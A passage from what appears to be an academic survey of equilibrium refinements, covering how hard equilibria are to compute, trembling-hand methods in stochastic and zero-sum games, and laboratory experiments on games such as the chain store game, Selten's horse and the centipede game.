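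### Games without a last move

The sequence form does not help if the tree is infinite. For example, the market with demand inertia that Selten studied has an infinite tree if it has no last period. One can instead treat it as a stochastic game, in which play moves between a finite number of states, defined, for example, by how many customers each firm has. The firms' prices determine how likely each next state is, and future profits count for less than present ones.

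A stationary strategy depends only on the current state. A player's value in a state is then the current payoff plus the discounted average value of the next state. A game with 100 states and two players, each with five choices in every state, has 1,000 probabilities and 200 values to find, however long it lasts. Eibelshäuser and colleagues trace a path from a prior to a stationary equilibrium of any finite discounted stochastic game. Their method uses a logarithmic term, which guarantees that the path reaches an equilibrium and also makes the computation much faster. Their program is publicly available.

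Players in a stationary equilibrium respond optimally in every state, including states that play never reaches. This rules out empty threats but not weakly dominated choices within a state. A game with one state and no future is an ordinary payoff table, where logarithmic tracing with a fixed η need not eliminate such choices, as in the T/B game.

*The Logarithmic Stochastic Tracing Procedure* also searches for several equilibria by tracing the same game from many priors, since the equilibrium reached can depend on the prior. This can also show which region of priors leads to each equilibrium. These regions are the counterpart of Liu's source sets. The search can miss an equilibrium whose region is small. In the A/B game, for example, only 1/56 of the priors lead to (A, A), so 20 random priors would miss it about 70 per cent of the time.

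## How hard these equilibria are to compute

The path-following programs in the previous section often needed half an hour or more for games with a few hundred endings. Better programs would help, but computer scientists also ask whether any program could be fast on every game, where "fast" means that the number of steps grows like some fixed power of the problem's size n. *Hard-to-Solve Bimatrix Games* (Savani and von Stengel, 2006) compares a method that takes n³ steps with one that takes 2ⁿ. At one step a minute, both solve a problem of size 10 in about 17 hours. In the same time, a computer 65,536 times as fast can solve size 400 with the first method but only size 26 with the second.

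### Classes of problems

Researchers sort the problems for which they know no fast method into classes. A problem is complete for a class if it belongs to the class and a fast method for it would yield a fast method for every other problem there. These classes matter for equilibria:

- *NP* contains problems where a computer can check a proposed solution quickly, although finding one may take very long. A problem is NP-hard if a fast method for it would solve all of these.
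- *PPAD* contains problems that amount to following a line. Picture a network of 2ⁿ points in which each point has at most one arrow in and one arrow out, and a short program computes any point's neighbours. Given one end of a line, the task is to find any other end. One must exist, but the line may be extremely long.
- *PLS* contains problems that amount to climbing a hill until no neighbouring point is higher. There is always a top, but the climb may take exponentially many steps.
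- *FIXP* contains problems of finding a point that a continuous function leaves unchanged. Games with three or more players belong here because their equilibria can involve irrational probabilities. In the version called FIXPₐ, the task is to get within a given distance of an exact solution.
- *PSPACE* contains everything a computer can solve with a moderate amount of memory, however long it takes. It includes NP, PPAD and PLS.

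*The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (Daskalakis, Goldberg and Papadimitriou, 2009) and work by Chen, Deng and Teng showed that finding one Nash equilibrium of a two-player payoff table is PPAD-complete. With three or more players, the problem is FIXP-complete.

### The equilibrium that tracing selects

In the A/B game, one line leads from the prior to (B, B), and another joins (A, A) to the mixed equilibrium. All three equilibria are ends of lines, so a search for *some* equilibrium may stop at any of them. The tracing procedure must find the other end of the line that starts at the prior. Goldberg, Papadimitriou and Savani (2010) proved in *The Complexity of the Homotopy Method, Equilibrium Selection, and Lemke-Howson Solutions* that finding that end is PSPACE-complete, even with two players.

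The two problems differ in how easy it is to check an answer. Looking at a point's neighbours is enough to confirm that it is an end of a line. But there is no known short proof that it is the end of the line that starts at the prior, and following that line may take exponentially many steps.

The proof turns an arbitrary line into a game:

1. It represents the lines of a network as thin tubes inside a cube, and defines a continuous function that moves every point of the cube except at the tubes' loose ends.
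2. It builds a two-player game whose payoffs make the players imitate the arithmetic of this function. One part of the game works as a switch between a simple function, with a single fixed point near a corner of the cube, and the full one.
3. As the tracing procedure moves from the starting game to the real one, the switch turns, and the equilibrium slides along the tube that begins at that corner until it reaches the other end.

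A fast method for finding the traced equilibrium would therefore find the other end of any such line, a problem already known to be PSPACE-complete. In some games t also reverses direction exponentially many times along the path. Goldberg and colleagues prove that finding the equilibria reached by several other path methods, including Lemke and Howson's, is also PSPACE-complete.

This is a serious problem for tracing as a model of how players reason. The classical defence of Nash equilibrium assumes that everybody knows what the theory recommends. If a theorist tells Ann and Bob that the answer is (B, B), they can quickly check that neither gains by deviating. But in a large enough game they could not check that the theory selects this equilibrium rather than another, and players who can't work out the recommendation can't use it to coordinate. Harsanyi could reply that he was defining what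 ideally rational players would do, however much computation it took. That would defend the definition, but it would not support the idea that actual players converge by thinking the procedure through.

The theorem concerns the worst games of each size, and its proof uses elaborately constructed games. In the A/B game, the whole path contains one switch. In experiments by von Stengel and colleagues, the number of steps grew roughly in proportion to the size of the game. Goldberg and colleagues leave open how hard it is to compute the normal-form perfect equilibrium that von Stengel's method reaches from a completely mixed start.

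### Finding a perfect equilibrium and recognising one

Requiring perfection adds little to the difficulty of finding an equilibrium. Every perfect equilibrium is a Nash equilibrium, so finding a perfect one is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium. Hansen and Nie (2026) explain in *On Existence and Computational Complexity of Quasi-strict Equilibria* that it is no harder for two-player payoff tables, because von Stengel's path puts the problem in PPAD. They also report that Etessami, Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen placed the problem in FIXPₐ for tables with more players.

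Game trees took more work because trembles at single moves seem to require the agent normal form, where the equations are highly nonlinear. Farina and Gatti (2016), in *Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibrium Computation in Two-Player Games*, showed how to put these trembles into the sequence form instead. Lemke's algorithm then applies, and finding an extensive-form perfect equilibrium is PPAD-complete. For trees with more players, Etessami showed in *The complexity of computing a (quasi-)perfect equilibrium* (2014) that the main refinements are also about as hard to compute as a Nash equilibrium.

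A computer can check whether a strategy profile is a Nash equilibrium by comparing each player's payoff with the payoffs from that player's alternatives. In a two-player game, it can then check whether the equilibrium is perfect by testing for weakly dominated strategies. With three players, checking perfection is NP-hard, as Hansen, Miltersen and Sørensen proved in 2010. The computer has to decide whether any pattern of independent trembles supports the equilibrium, and there are infinitely many patterns.

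*The Complexity of Equilibrium Refinements in Potential Games* (Anagnostides, Balcan and colleagues, 2026) shows that checking whether a given profile is perfect stays NP-hard even if the three players always receive the same payoff. Yet finding a perfect equilibrium of such a game is easy. Suppose each player makes every unintended choice with probability ε. The computer calculates the expected common payoff for each combination of intended choices and picks the combination that is best when ε is small. No player can gain by deviating from it, because a gain for one would raise the common payoff, and no combination has a higher one. This search produces an equilibrium and the trembles that support it, whereas checking requires finding trembles that support a given profile.

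### Treating the tremble as a symbol

Games with a common payoff are the simplest potential games. In a potential game, when one player alone deviates, a single function of everyone's choices changes by exactly as much as that player's payoff. Drivers choosing routes through a congested network are a standard example. If players keep switching to better replies, the function keeps rising, so they must eventually reach a pure equilibrium. Finding one is PLS-complete when there are many players and a compact formula gives the payoffs. Anagnostides and colleagues prove that finding a pure perfect or proper equilibrium is also PLS-complete.

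The method treats each payoff as a polynomial in ε and never gives ε a numerical value. The computer compares two polynomials by their coefficients, starting with the lowest power of ε. For example, 1 − 3ε is larger than 1 − 5ε + 100ε² for all small enough ε > 0, because the constants are equal and −3 is greater than −5. A program that set ε to 0.1 would get 0.7 and 1.5 and choose wrongly, because the first polynomial is larger only when ε is below 0.02.

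Trembles can make the search for an equilibrium much longer. In one family of games, each trio of players decides a question by majority vote. Once a trio is unanimous, no single member can change its decision, so the players soon stop at a Nash equilibrium, like the three voters who all vote for B. If the others may tremble, each vote has a small chance of changing the decision, so the players keep switching to better choices, sometimes for exponentially many steps.

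Trembles can also shorten the climb. Suppose two extra players can each choose d or e, and everybody gets a large reward if both choose e. Without trembles, if both start at d, neither gains by switching alone, and the other players may face a long climb. With trembles, each of the two switches to e in case the other plays e by mistake, and the climb ends quickly.

### When a tiny tremble is not tiny enough

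Solving the perturbed game for a very small ε is a reliable way to compute a perfect equilibrium of a two-player game, because the equations are linear and an ε with a moderate number of digits is always small enough. With more players, this method can fail badly.

For every n, Anagnostides and colleagues construct a potential game with 4n + 1 players, each with two choices. For every ε from 1/2^(2ⁿ) up to ½, the perturbed game has an equilibrium that differs from every Nash equilibrium of the original game by at least ½ in some player's probability of choosing an action. With 21 players, ε has to be below about 2 × 10⁻¹⁰ to avoid this. With 41 players the limit is about 6 × 10⁻³⁰⁹, near the smallest positive number that ordinary computer arithmetic can represent. With 81 players the limit has more than 300,000 zeros after the decimal point.

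The construction relies on repeated squaring. The players form a chain in which each one's probability of some choice is the square of the previous one's: ½, ¼, 1/16, 1/256 and so on. The last player in the chain always prefers to make this probability as small as possible. A monitor watches each link and changes its own choice if the link's probability is less than the square of the one before. (Payoffs can contain products of different players' probabilities but not squares, so each link has a duplicate, and another monitor compares the two.)

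In the original game the last probability is exactly 0. Since the chain starts at ½, at least one probability must differ from the square it should match, so at least one monitor reacts. In the perturbed game the last probability can't go below ε. If ε is at least as large as the square that the last probability should match, no monitor has a reason to react. A program that returned this equilibrium would have solved the perturbed game correctly, but its answer would be far from any equilibrium of the original game.

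Anagnostides and colleagues fit the same construction into a three-player game in which the players have more choices. They note that a profile can therefore be an extremely accurate approximate equilibrium and still be far from any exact one. The same can happen with path-following programs that stop a short distance from the real game, so a small final value of s does not prove that the result is close to a perfect equilibrium.

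### Ranking billions of plans

The usual way to compute a proper equilibrium ranks all of a player's plans and gives worse ones probabilities smaller by powers of ε, but a player in a game tree may have billions of plans. Zhang and colleagues prove that finding a best reply under this scheme is as hard as counting the solutions of an NP problem.

Their method avoids this problem by ranking the decisions instead. Suppose a player faces three decisions, and getting them wrong loses 1, 2 and 5. The method gives these mistakes probabilities of δ, δ² and δ³, where δ is tiny. We then have to prove that some lottery over all eight plans has these error rates and makes plans rarer the more they lose. Getting the first two decisions wrong loses 3, so that plan has to be rarer than the single mistake that loses 2 and more common than the one that loses 5. A probability of δ²·⁵ works. We also add δ²·⁵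 to the plan with no mistakes and subtract it from each of the two single mistakes, which leaves both error rates unchanged. The other combinations work in the same way. The proof relies on this lottery existing, but the program only has to sort the three losses.

Finding a proper equilibrium in a game tree is no harder than finding a Nash equilibrium. But in polytope games, a broader class in which linear inequalities describe each player's strategies, finding a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even with two players. One example of such a strategy set is all the ways of routing traffic through a network. Zhang and colleagues describe polytope games as the first natural class of games in which a refinement is harder to compute than a Nash equilibrium. Checking whether a given strategy profile is a proper equilibrium is NP-hard even for a two-player payoff table.

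### Two-player zero-sum trees

The problem becomes much easier when one player's gain is always the other's loss, as in poker for two. Each player then looks for the strategy with the best guaranteed payoff. In the sequence form this is a linear program, which means maximising a linear expression subject to linear constraints, and computers solve such problems in polynomial time. Researchers have extended this to one refinement after another, and Ganzfried lists the results:

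| Refinement | What the trembles cover | Year published |
|---|---|---|
| **Normal-form perfect** | Whole plans | 2006 |
| **Sequential** | Beliefs only | 2006 |
| **Normal-form proper** | Whole plans, with worse ones rarer | 2008 |
| **Quasi-perfect** | Moves, ignoring one's own later mistakes | 2010 |
| **Extensive-form perfect** | Single moves | 2017 |
| **One-sided quasi-perfect** | Only the moves of a fallible opponent | 2021 |
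| **Quasi-proper** | As quasi-perfect, with worse moves rarer | 2021 |
| **Observable perfect** | Mistakes that everybody can see | 2023 |
| **Extensive-form proper** | Single moves, with worse ones rarer | 2026 |

Ganzfried proved the last result in 2026, and he credits ChatGPT with a substantial role in developing the theorem and its proof.

The algorithms for all these problems have to find the exact limit as ε goes to zero. A linear program has a solution in which only a certain set of variables, called the basis, can differ from zero. Given the basis, linear equations determine the solution, and each probability is a ratio of two polynomials in ε. If the same basis works for every smaller ε, so do these formulas, and the lowest-order terms of the polynomials give the limit.

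Farina, Gatti and Sandholm (2018), in *Practical Exact Algorithm for Trembling-Hand Equilibrium Refinements in Games*, search for such a basis. According to a reviewer for NIPS (2018), the conference that published the paper, their program keeps reducing ε until a test shows that the basis would not change if ε were reduced further. The program was several orders of magnitude faster than earlier methods and quickly solved game trees with tens of thousands of nodes.

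Ganzfried instead calculates a safe ε in advance from the number of equations and the size of their coefficients. When the coefficients have the form a + bε, with a and b equal to −1, 0 or 1, his formula gives about 1.3 × 10⁻¹⁰ for ten equations and about 4 × 10⁻¹⁸⁹ for 100. The number of digits grows only polynomially with the size of the game, unlike in the chain of squarings. Ganzfried does not claim that the method is efficient in practice.

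At points that play never reaches in the limit, we also have to take the limit of a ratio of probabilities. In the Out/In tree, the player goes In with probability ε/(1 + ε), and goes In and then chooses G with probability ε/(1 + ε)². Both tend to 0, so their limits don't determine what the player would do after In. The ratio of the second to the first, 1/(1 + ε), tends to 1, so the player would choose G.

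### Do refined strategies play better?

In a zero-sum game, every equilibrium strategy guarantees the same payoff against a perfect opponent. A refinement can therefore help only against an opponent who errs, because it makes better use of positions that a perfect opponent would never allow. Farina and Sandholm designed the one-sided version for a computer that makes no mistakes playing someone who does (*Equilibrium Refinement for the Age of Machines*, 2021).

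*Learning Extensive-Form Perfect Equilibria in Two-Player Zero-Sum Sequential Games* (Bernasconi, Marchesi and Trovò, 2024) tested this idea with an algorithm that follows the equilibria of games with both trembles and a smoothing term, as the smooth paths of the previous sections do. The algorithm improves its strategies by passing repeatedly over the game tree, and it provably converges to an extensive-form perfect equilibrium. In experiments, its strategies were much more robust to players' mistakes than those of leading algorithms that aim only at a Nash equilibrium.

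Refinement can also help against a perfect opponent if a program solves the game in pieces. Programs that beat the best humans at no-limit poker first compute a rough strategy for the whole game, called a blueprint, and then, during play, improve the part they have reached. They can't assume that the opponent has followed the blueprint so far. One remedy is to solve a modified subgame in which the opponent may enter or take the payoff that the blueprint would have allowed.

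Kubíček, Lisý and Sandholm (2026) illustrate the problem with a coin game in *Equilibrium Refinements Improve Subgame Solving in Imperfect-Information Games*. An opponent hides a coin heads or tails up. The program can guess, winning 1 if it is right and 0 otherwise, or forfeit and lose 1. Suppose the blueprint forfeits half the time and guesses heads otherwise. In the modified subgame, the opponent gains nothing by entering, so the program never has to carry out its plan, and forfeiting half the time remains an equilibrium, much like the incumbent's empty threat. In the real game, play always reaches the program's decision. The opponent can then hold the program to an average of −½ by hiding tails, whereas guessing heads and tails equally often would have earned the program ½.

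The remedy is to add a tremble only at the opponent's choice between entering and staying out. The program then has to plan sensibly inside the subgame, so it never forfeits. How often it should guess heads still depends on the assumed trembles, which Kubíček and colleagues make proportional to how often the blueprint's opponent would reach each position.

They tested this on small versions of Goofspiel (a bidding game with cards), Leduc hold'em (a miniature poker) and Liar's dice. For each game they took 25 blueprints from different stages of a self-play algorithm and generated 20 more at random. They then measured how much the improved strategy could lose to a perfectly responding opponent. Adding the trembles did not increase this loss and often reduced it, in some cases by more than half. The results matched those of a common shortcut, which assumes that the opponent has followed the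 blueprint, but without the shortcut's risk of producing a strategy worse than the blueprint.

Kubíček and colleagues also played the methods against one another in larger versions of Goofspiel and Liar's dice. The shortcut did well in Goofspiel and poorly in Liar's dice, and another way of modifying the subgame did the reverse. The version with trembles based on the blueprint did well in both.

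## What people do in experiments

Under backward induction, the incumbent in the chain store game accommodates all twenty entrants. In *The Chain Store Paradox*, a 1974 working paper published in a journal in 1978, Selten wrote that he did not expect well-informed players to follow this theory. Under his payoffs, as given in Trockel's *The Chain-Store Paradox Revisited* (1986), the incumbent earns 40 by accommodating everyone. If it fights seven early entrants and this keeps the next nine out, it already earns 45, or 5 for each town left alone.

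Selten's explanation was limited rationality. He proposed that people make decisions on several levels, only one of which is careful reasoning, so a person can understand the induction argument and still not act on it.

Backward induction and trembling-hand perfection describe ideal players, whose mistakes are at most vanishingly rare, so experiments with real people cannot refute them as descriptions of ideal play. But economists also use these concepts to predict what firms and voters will do, and those predictions can be wrong.

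### Fighting entrants in the laboratory

Jung, Kagel and Levin (1994), in *On the Existence of Predatory Pricing*, had one monopolist face a different entrant in each of eight periods. In any single period, "weak" monopolists earned more by accommodating the entrant, and "strong" ones earned more by fighting. Weak monopolists often fought the early entrants, even when the experimenters had included no strong monopolists for them to imitate. In Kreps and Wilson's reputation model, a weak monopolist gains by fighting only because entrants suspect that it might be strong. The players may have come to the experiment with that suspicion, but the results contradicted several of the model's predictions.

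Experiments that resemble markets more closely have produced mixed evidence of predatory pricing. Bruttel and Glöckner (2017) review one study that found none, even under very favourable conditions, and another, by Harrison in 1988, that found some. Goeree and Gomez could not replicate Harrison's result with his design, but they found predatory pricing with a simpler one.

Trockel argued that a small change to the game tree makes deterrence rational. The incumbent secretly fixes its reaction before the entrant decides. Neither player learns anything new, but the entrant must now form a belief about a plan that already exists. Staying out for fear of a fight is then a sequential equilibrium. With a single town it is still not trembling-hand perfect, because if the entrant might enter by mistake, the incumbent does better by planning not to fight.

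Duman (2020), in *Does Informational Equivalence Preserve Strategic Behavior?*, tested this version with 96 students as incumbents and 480 as entrants. Eight incumbents always accommodated and none always fought. Two-fifths of the entrants always entered, but each aggressive choice an entrant had seen lowered the odds of entry by about a fifth. With Selten's payoffs, the incumbents earned 47 Turkish lira on average, compared with 40 from accommodating every entrant, so fighting some of the time paid slightly.

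### Relying on others to avoid a costly mistake

The chain store game requires a long chain of reasoning, but people also depart from backward induction in games with only two moves. Randolph Beard and Richard Beil studied one in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (1994). Ann can take $9.75, or she can let Bob choose between two outcomes. One gives her $10 and Bob $5, and the other gives her $3 and Bob $4.75. Bob earns more from the first, which is also Ann's best outcome, so by backward induction she lets him choose.

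Of 35 players in Ann's position, 23 took the safe payment of 9.75. This makes sense if they thought Bob might make a mistake. If he picks the wrong outcome with probability ε, letting him choose is worth 10 − 7ε to Ann, which is less than 9.75 once ε exceeds 3.6 per cent. Two of the twelve Bobs who got to choose picked the wrong outcome, so the safe payment was the better choice on average. The mistake loses Bob only 25 cents, and players who choose somewhat randomly often make mistakes that small.

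When Beard and Beil reduced the safe payment to $7, only 5 of 25 players took it. If those five cared only about their expected payoff, they must have thought a mistake more than 43 per cent likely, yet every Bob who got to choose picked the better outcome. A dislike of risk explains their choice at least as plausibly as a belief in large trembles.

Selten's definition lets ε go to zero, so Ann trusts Bob in the perfect equilibrium with either safe payment. Rosenthal (1981), in *Games of Perfect Information, Predatory Pricing and the Chain-Store Paradox*, proposed that players instead assign their own probabilities to every later choice and reason backwards, as in a one-person decision. This approach fits Ann's problem better, but the theorist has to know what she believes.

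### Selten's horse with real players

In Selten's horse, perfection rules out D followed by L, which gives the players 3, 2 and 2, in favour of C followed by c, which gives everyone 1. Neugebauer and colleagues tested this with 378 people in Magdeburg. In each period, subjects chose how often to make each move, and a computer played the game 100 times. One set of sessions lasted 50 periods and paid subjects about €16 on average, while the others lasted between 111 and 230 periods and paid about €26 to €28 on average. Some subjects stayed in the same group of three, and others changed partners.

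Sadanand and Tsakas (2023), in *Selten’s Horse*, ran a simpler version with 96 people in Cyprus, who played 50 rounds, changed roles and earned about €13.70. They also ran a version in which player 3 moves first but nobody sees the move. The outcomes were:

| Experiment | D, then L (not perfect) | C, then c (perfect) |
|---|---|---|
| **Neugebauer and colleagues, 50 periods, changing partners** | 37% | 17% |
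| **Neugebauer and colleagues, 111–230 periods, changing partners** | 41% | 16% |
| **Neugebauer and colleagues, 111–230 periods, fixed groups** | 73% | 10% |
| **Sadanand and Tsakas, usual order** | 31% | 15% |
| **Sadanand and Tsakas, player 3 first** | 32% | 10% |

Selten was still right that player 2, if called on to move, would choose d. In Neugebauer and colleagues' sessions, player 2's most common strategy was to choose d every time, and in Sadanand and Tsakas's usual version of the game, player 2 chose d nearly three-quarters of the time.

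The prediction failed because player 3 did not react strongly enough to the other players' choices. If player 1 chooses D half the time and player 2 always chooses d, then L is worth 1 to player 3 and R only ½, so player 3 sticks with L. The three players then earn 3.5, 3 and 1 on average. This is not an equilibrium, because player 1 could get 4 by always choosing C. But player 3 would then soon switch to R. Player 1 therefore gains by continuing to choose D half the time, at least when the game is repeated, and players 1 and 2 both earn far more than in the perfect equilibrium.

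Most subjects adjusted their choices towards whatever would have been best in the previous period. When Neugebauer and colleagues simulated players who always do this, moving one percentage point at a time, the simulation reached the perfect equilibrium after about 165 periods. The subjects followed similar paths for 50 periods, but in the longer sessions they settled away from that equilibrium.

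### What people infer from an unexpected message

Signalling games allow finer tests of refinements. A sender knows his own type and sends a message, and a receiver who sees only the message chooses a reply. The refinements differ in which types the receiver may believe sent an unexpected message. Sequential equilibrium allows any belief, but the receiver's reply must be optimal given that belief. The intuitive criterion rules out types that could not gain from the message, much as forward induction does. "Divine" equilibria also require the receiver to give more weight to the type that has more to gain, and the remaining refinements are stricter.

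Banks, Camerer and Porter (1990), in *An Experimental Analysis of Nash Refinements in Signaling Games*, ran 13 sessions with students and engineers. Six people formed new anonymous pairs in every period and played each game for ten periods. They earned 25 cents a point, or about $20 in a session. In six of the games there were two equilibria, one of which passed a refinement that the other failed. The table gives the outcomes in periods 6 to 10:

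| More refined against less refined | More refined | Less refined | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Sequential against merely Nash** | 73% | 22% | 5% |
| **Intuitive against sequential** | 68% | 3% | 29% |
| **Divine against intuitive** | 43% | 10% | 47% |
| **Universally divine against divine** | 37% | 32% | 31% |
| **Never a weak best response against universally divine** | 20% | 43% | 37% |
| **Stable against never a weak best response** | 56% | 6% | 38% |

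The game in the top row is the most like the entry game. Its less refined equilibrium depends on the receiver's threat to answer one message with a reply that would give the receiver nothing. In the later periods, 47 senders sent that message anyway, and no receiver carried out the threat.

The share of the more refined equilibrium ranges from 20 to 73 per cent across the six games. Because the refinements are nested, this equilibrium is stable in every game, so if people cared about stability, they would have chosen it about equally often in all six. This is a reason to doubt that people follow refinements up to divinity and then stop, as the table seems to suggest and as Banks and colleagues conclude in the abstract of the published article.

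The senders' own payoffs explain part of the variation. In these games both types send the same message in equilibrium, but senders tended to choose the message from the equilibrium that was better for their own type. In the game that tests the intuitive criterion, 90 per cent of one type and 50 per cent of the other sent the intuitive message. Receivers followed the theory more closely than senders did and rarely chose a weakly dominated reply.

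Brandts and Holt (1993), in *Adjustment Patterns and Equilibrium Selection in Experimental Signaling Games*, made the less refined equilibrium more common in some games by changing the payoffs without changing the equilibria. Early play shapes what receivers believe about each message, and those beliefs then affect what senders do. *Experience-weighted attraction learning in sender-receiver signaling games* finds that this account correctly predicts which way players switch, but not how fast.

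Forward induction has predicted play no better in richer settings. *Equilibrium dominance in experimental financial markets* tested a related criterion in markets where firms could burn money to signal their quality to investors. The criterion often failed when another equilibrium was better for everyone. Brandts, Cabrales and Charness (2003) gave players a game in which forward induction favours the entrant, but the incumbent usually kept the market.

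Sadanand and Tsakas describe experiments by Russell Cooper and colleagues on a game like Ann and Bob's choice between film and concert. The first mover usually got her favourite outcome, as forward induction implies when she has given up a good safe payoff. But she also got it when the safe payoff was too low to matter, and when there was none. Players seem to have given way to whoever moved first, even though they could not see the earlier move.

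### Safe or efficient

Experiments on coordination games test whether people choose the equilibrium that pays everyone more or the one that is safer. John Van Huyck, Raymond Battalio and Richard Beil ran the best-known experiment in 1990. Groups of 14 to 16 people each chose an effort from 1 to 7. Each person earned 60 cents, plus 20 cents times the lowest effort in the group, minus 10 cents times their own. The players are in equilibrium whenever they all choose the same number, and each earns $1.30 if that number is 7 but only 70 cents if it is 1.

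In all seven groups the lowest effort fell to 1 by the fourth round, and by the tenth round 72 per cent of the 107 subjects were choosing 1. Raising one's effort by a step gains 10 cents if everyone else's effort is at least that high, and loses 10 cents otherwise. In a group of 15, even a subject who is 95 per cent sure that each of the other 14 will go that high loses on average by raising their effort, because the chance that all 14 will do so is 0.95¹⁴, or about 49 per cent. When the same two people played together repeatedly, 12 of 14 pairs reached an effort of 7.

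In a 1992 two-player experiment by Cooper and colleagues, one choice always paid 800 points, and the other paid 1,000 if both players chose it and 0 otherwise. Without communication, 160 of the last 165 pairs played the safe equilibrium and none played the efficient one. When both players could send a message first, 150 of 165 pairs reached the efficient equilibrium. As in Charness's experiment, the players trusted such messages despite Aumann's objection.

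However, people do not always choose the risk-dominant equilibrium. Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim (2021), in *The determinants of efficient behavior in coordination games*, combined eight earlier experiments on two-player games of this kind with a new one that varied the payoffs systematically. Players chose the efficient action more often when it was also risk-dominant, but their behaviour still varied a great deal. They conclude that risk dominance is neither necessary nor sufficient for efficient play. In many experiments, people try for the efficient equilibrium at first and move to the safe one as they gain experience.

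In 2001, Battalio, Larry Samuelson and Van Huyck isolated one cause of the variation. In all three of their games, the efficient choice was the better reply exactly when the other player chose it with probability above 0.8, and each player got 45 if both chose it. The games differed in how much a player gained by choosing the better reply. When that gain was larger, players reached the safe equilibrium more often. The tracing procedure gives the same answer for all three games because their best replies are the same, but logit players with a given λ would behave differently from game to game.

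People also differ in how they play. Dal Bó and Fréchette (2025), in *Coordination and Cooperation*, found that subjects who chose the risky but efficient action in a simple coordination game were significantly more likely to cooperate in repeated games with no fixed end. Harsanyi assumed a common prior for all players, which leaves out such differences.

### Fitting noise to the data

Logit equilibrium is meant to describe imperfect players, so experiments test it more directly. The classic test is the centipede game, which McKelvey and Palfrey studied in 1992. Ann can take 40 cents and leave Bob 10, or pass. Each pass doubles both amounts and gives the other player the same choice. At the fourth move, Bob can take $3.20 and leave Ann 80 cents. If he passes, Ann gets $6.40 and he gets $1.60. By backward induction, Ann takes the 40 cents at once.

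In 281 games, only 7 per cent of the first movers did so. The table compares the observed behaviour with the agent version of logit equilibrium, for a precision of λ = 2 with payoffs in dollars:

| Move | Players who took the money when they could | Logit equilibrium, λ = 2 |
|---|---|---|
| **Ann's first** | 7% | 24% |
| **Bob's first** | 38% | 38% |
| **Ann's second** | 65% | 76% |
| **Bob's second** | 75% | 96% |

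A single parameter reproduces the rise from move to move. Bob passes at the end 4 per cent of the time, which slightly reduces Ann's expected loss from passing at her second move, so she passes there 24 per cent of the time. Bob therefore expects about $1.05 from passing at his first move and 80 cents from taking, so passing is better. Small errors late in the game thus make large departures from backward induction worthwhile at the beginning.

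McKelvey and Palfrey first explained their data by assuming that a few players were altruists who always pass. In 1998 they found that noise alone could explain the behaviour. Crosetto and Mantovani (2012), in *Availability of Information and Representation Effects in the Centipede Game*, describe a similar split in the wider literature, between explanations based on failures of backward induction and those based on preferences that make passing an equilibrium. A quarter of the Bobs gave up $1.60 at their last move, when they had no later move to consider, which suggests that preferences play a role.

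McKelvey and Palfrey also ran 100 games with all payoffs four times as large, which are a harder test of the logit model. For a logit player, this change is the same as quadrupling λ. At λ = 8 in the original units, the model predicts that 76 per cent of first movers will take the money at once, but only 15 per cent did. One can fit both sets of games by choosing a different λ for each, but λ then summarizes the data and does not predict behaviour at new stakes. This illustrates the objection that quantal response models can fit almost anything.

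*Stationary Concepts for Experimental 2x2-Games* (Selten and Chmura, 2008) compares five concepts on two-player games that have only mixed equilibria. One of them, impulse balance, assumes that players settle where their reasons to move in either direction cancel out. It performed at least as well as quantal response equilibrium, even though it has no parameter to estimate in these games. *Impulse Response Dynamics in Weakest Link Games* (Goerg, Sadrieh and Neugebauer, 2016) studies games in which the lowest effort determines everyone's payoff. It reports that quantal response, risk dominance and payoff dominance all failed to account for differences between treatments, and it uses a model of step-by-step adjustment instead.

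Sadanand and Tsakas fitted a logit formula with one λ to play in Selten's horse. The fit was close: C was at 54 per cent in both the data and the model, and c was at 26 per cent in the data and 25 in the model. But they calculated expected payoffs from what the other players had done, so they tested noisy replies rather than a full equilibrium. They also estimated λ separately for 16 groups, with payoffs ten times Selten's, and the estimates ranged from 0, which means random choice, to 0.135.

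Neugebauer and colleagues tracked λ over time. In the 50-period sessions the estimated errors shrank, as expected if players move along the logit path, which in this game leads to the perfect equilibrium. In the sessions of up to 230 periods, the players stopped well short of that equilibrium. With changing partners, the share of games that ended in the perfect outcome fell from 19 per cent in the first 50 periods to 15 per cent in the last 50.
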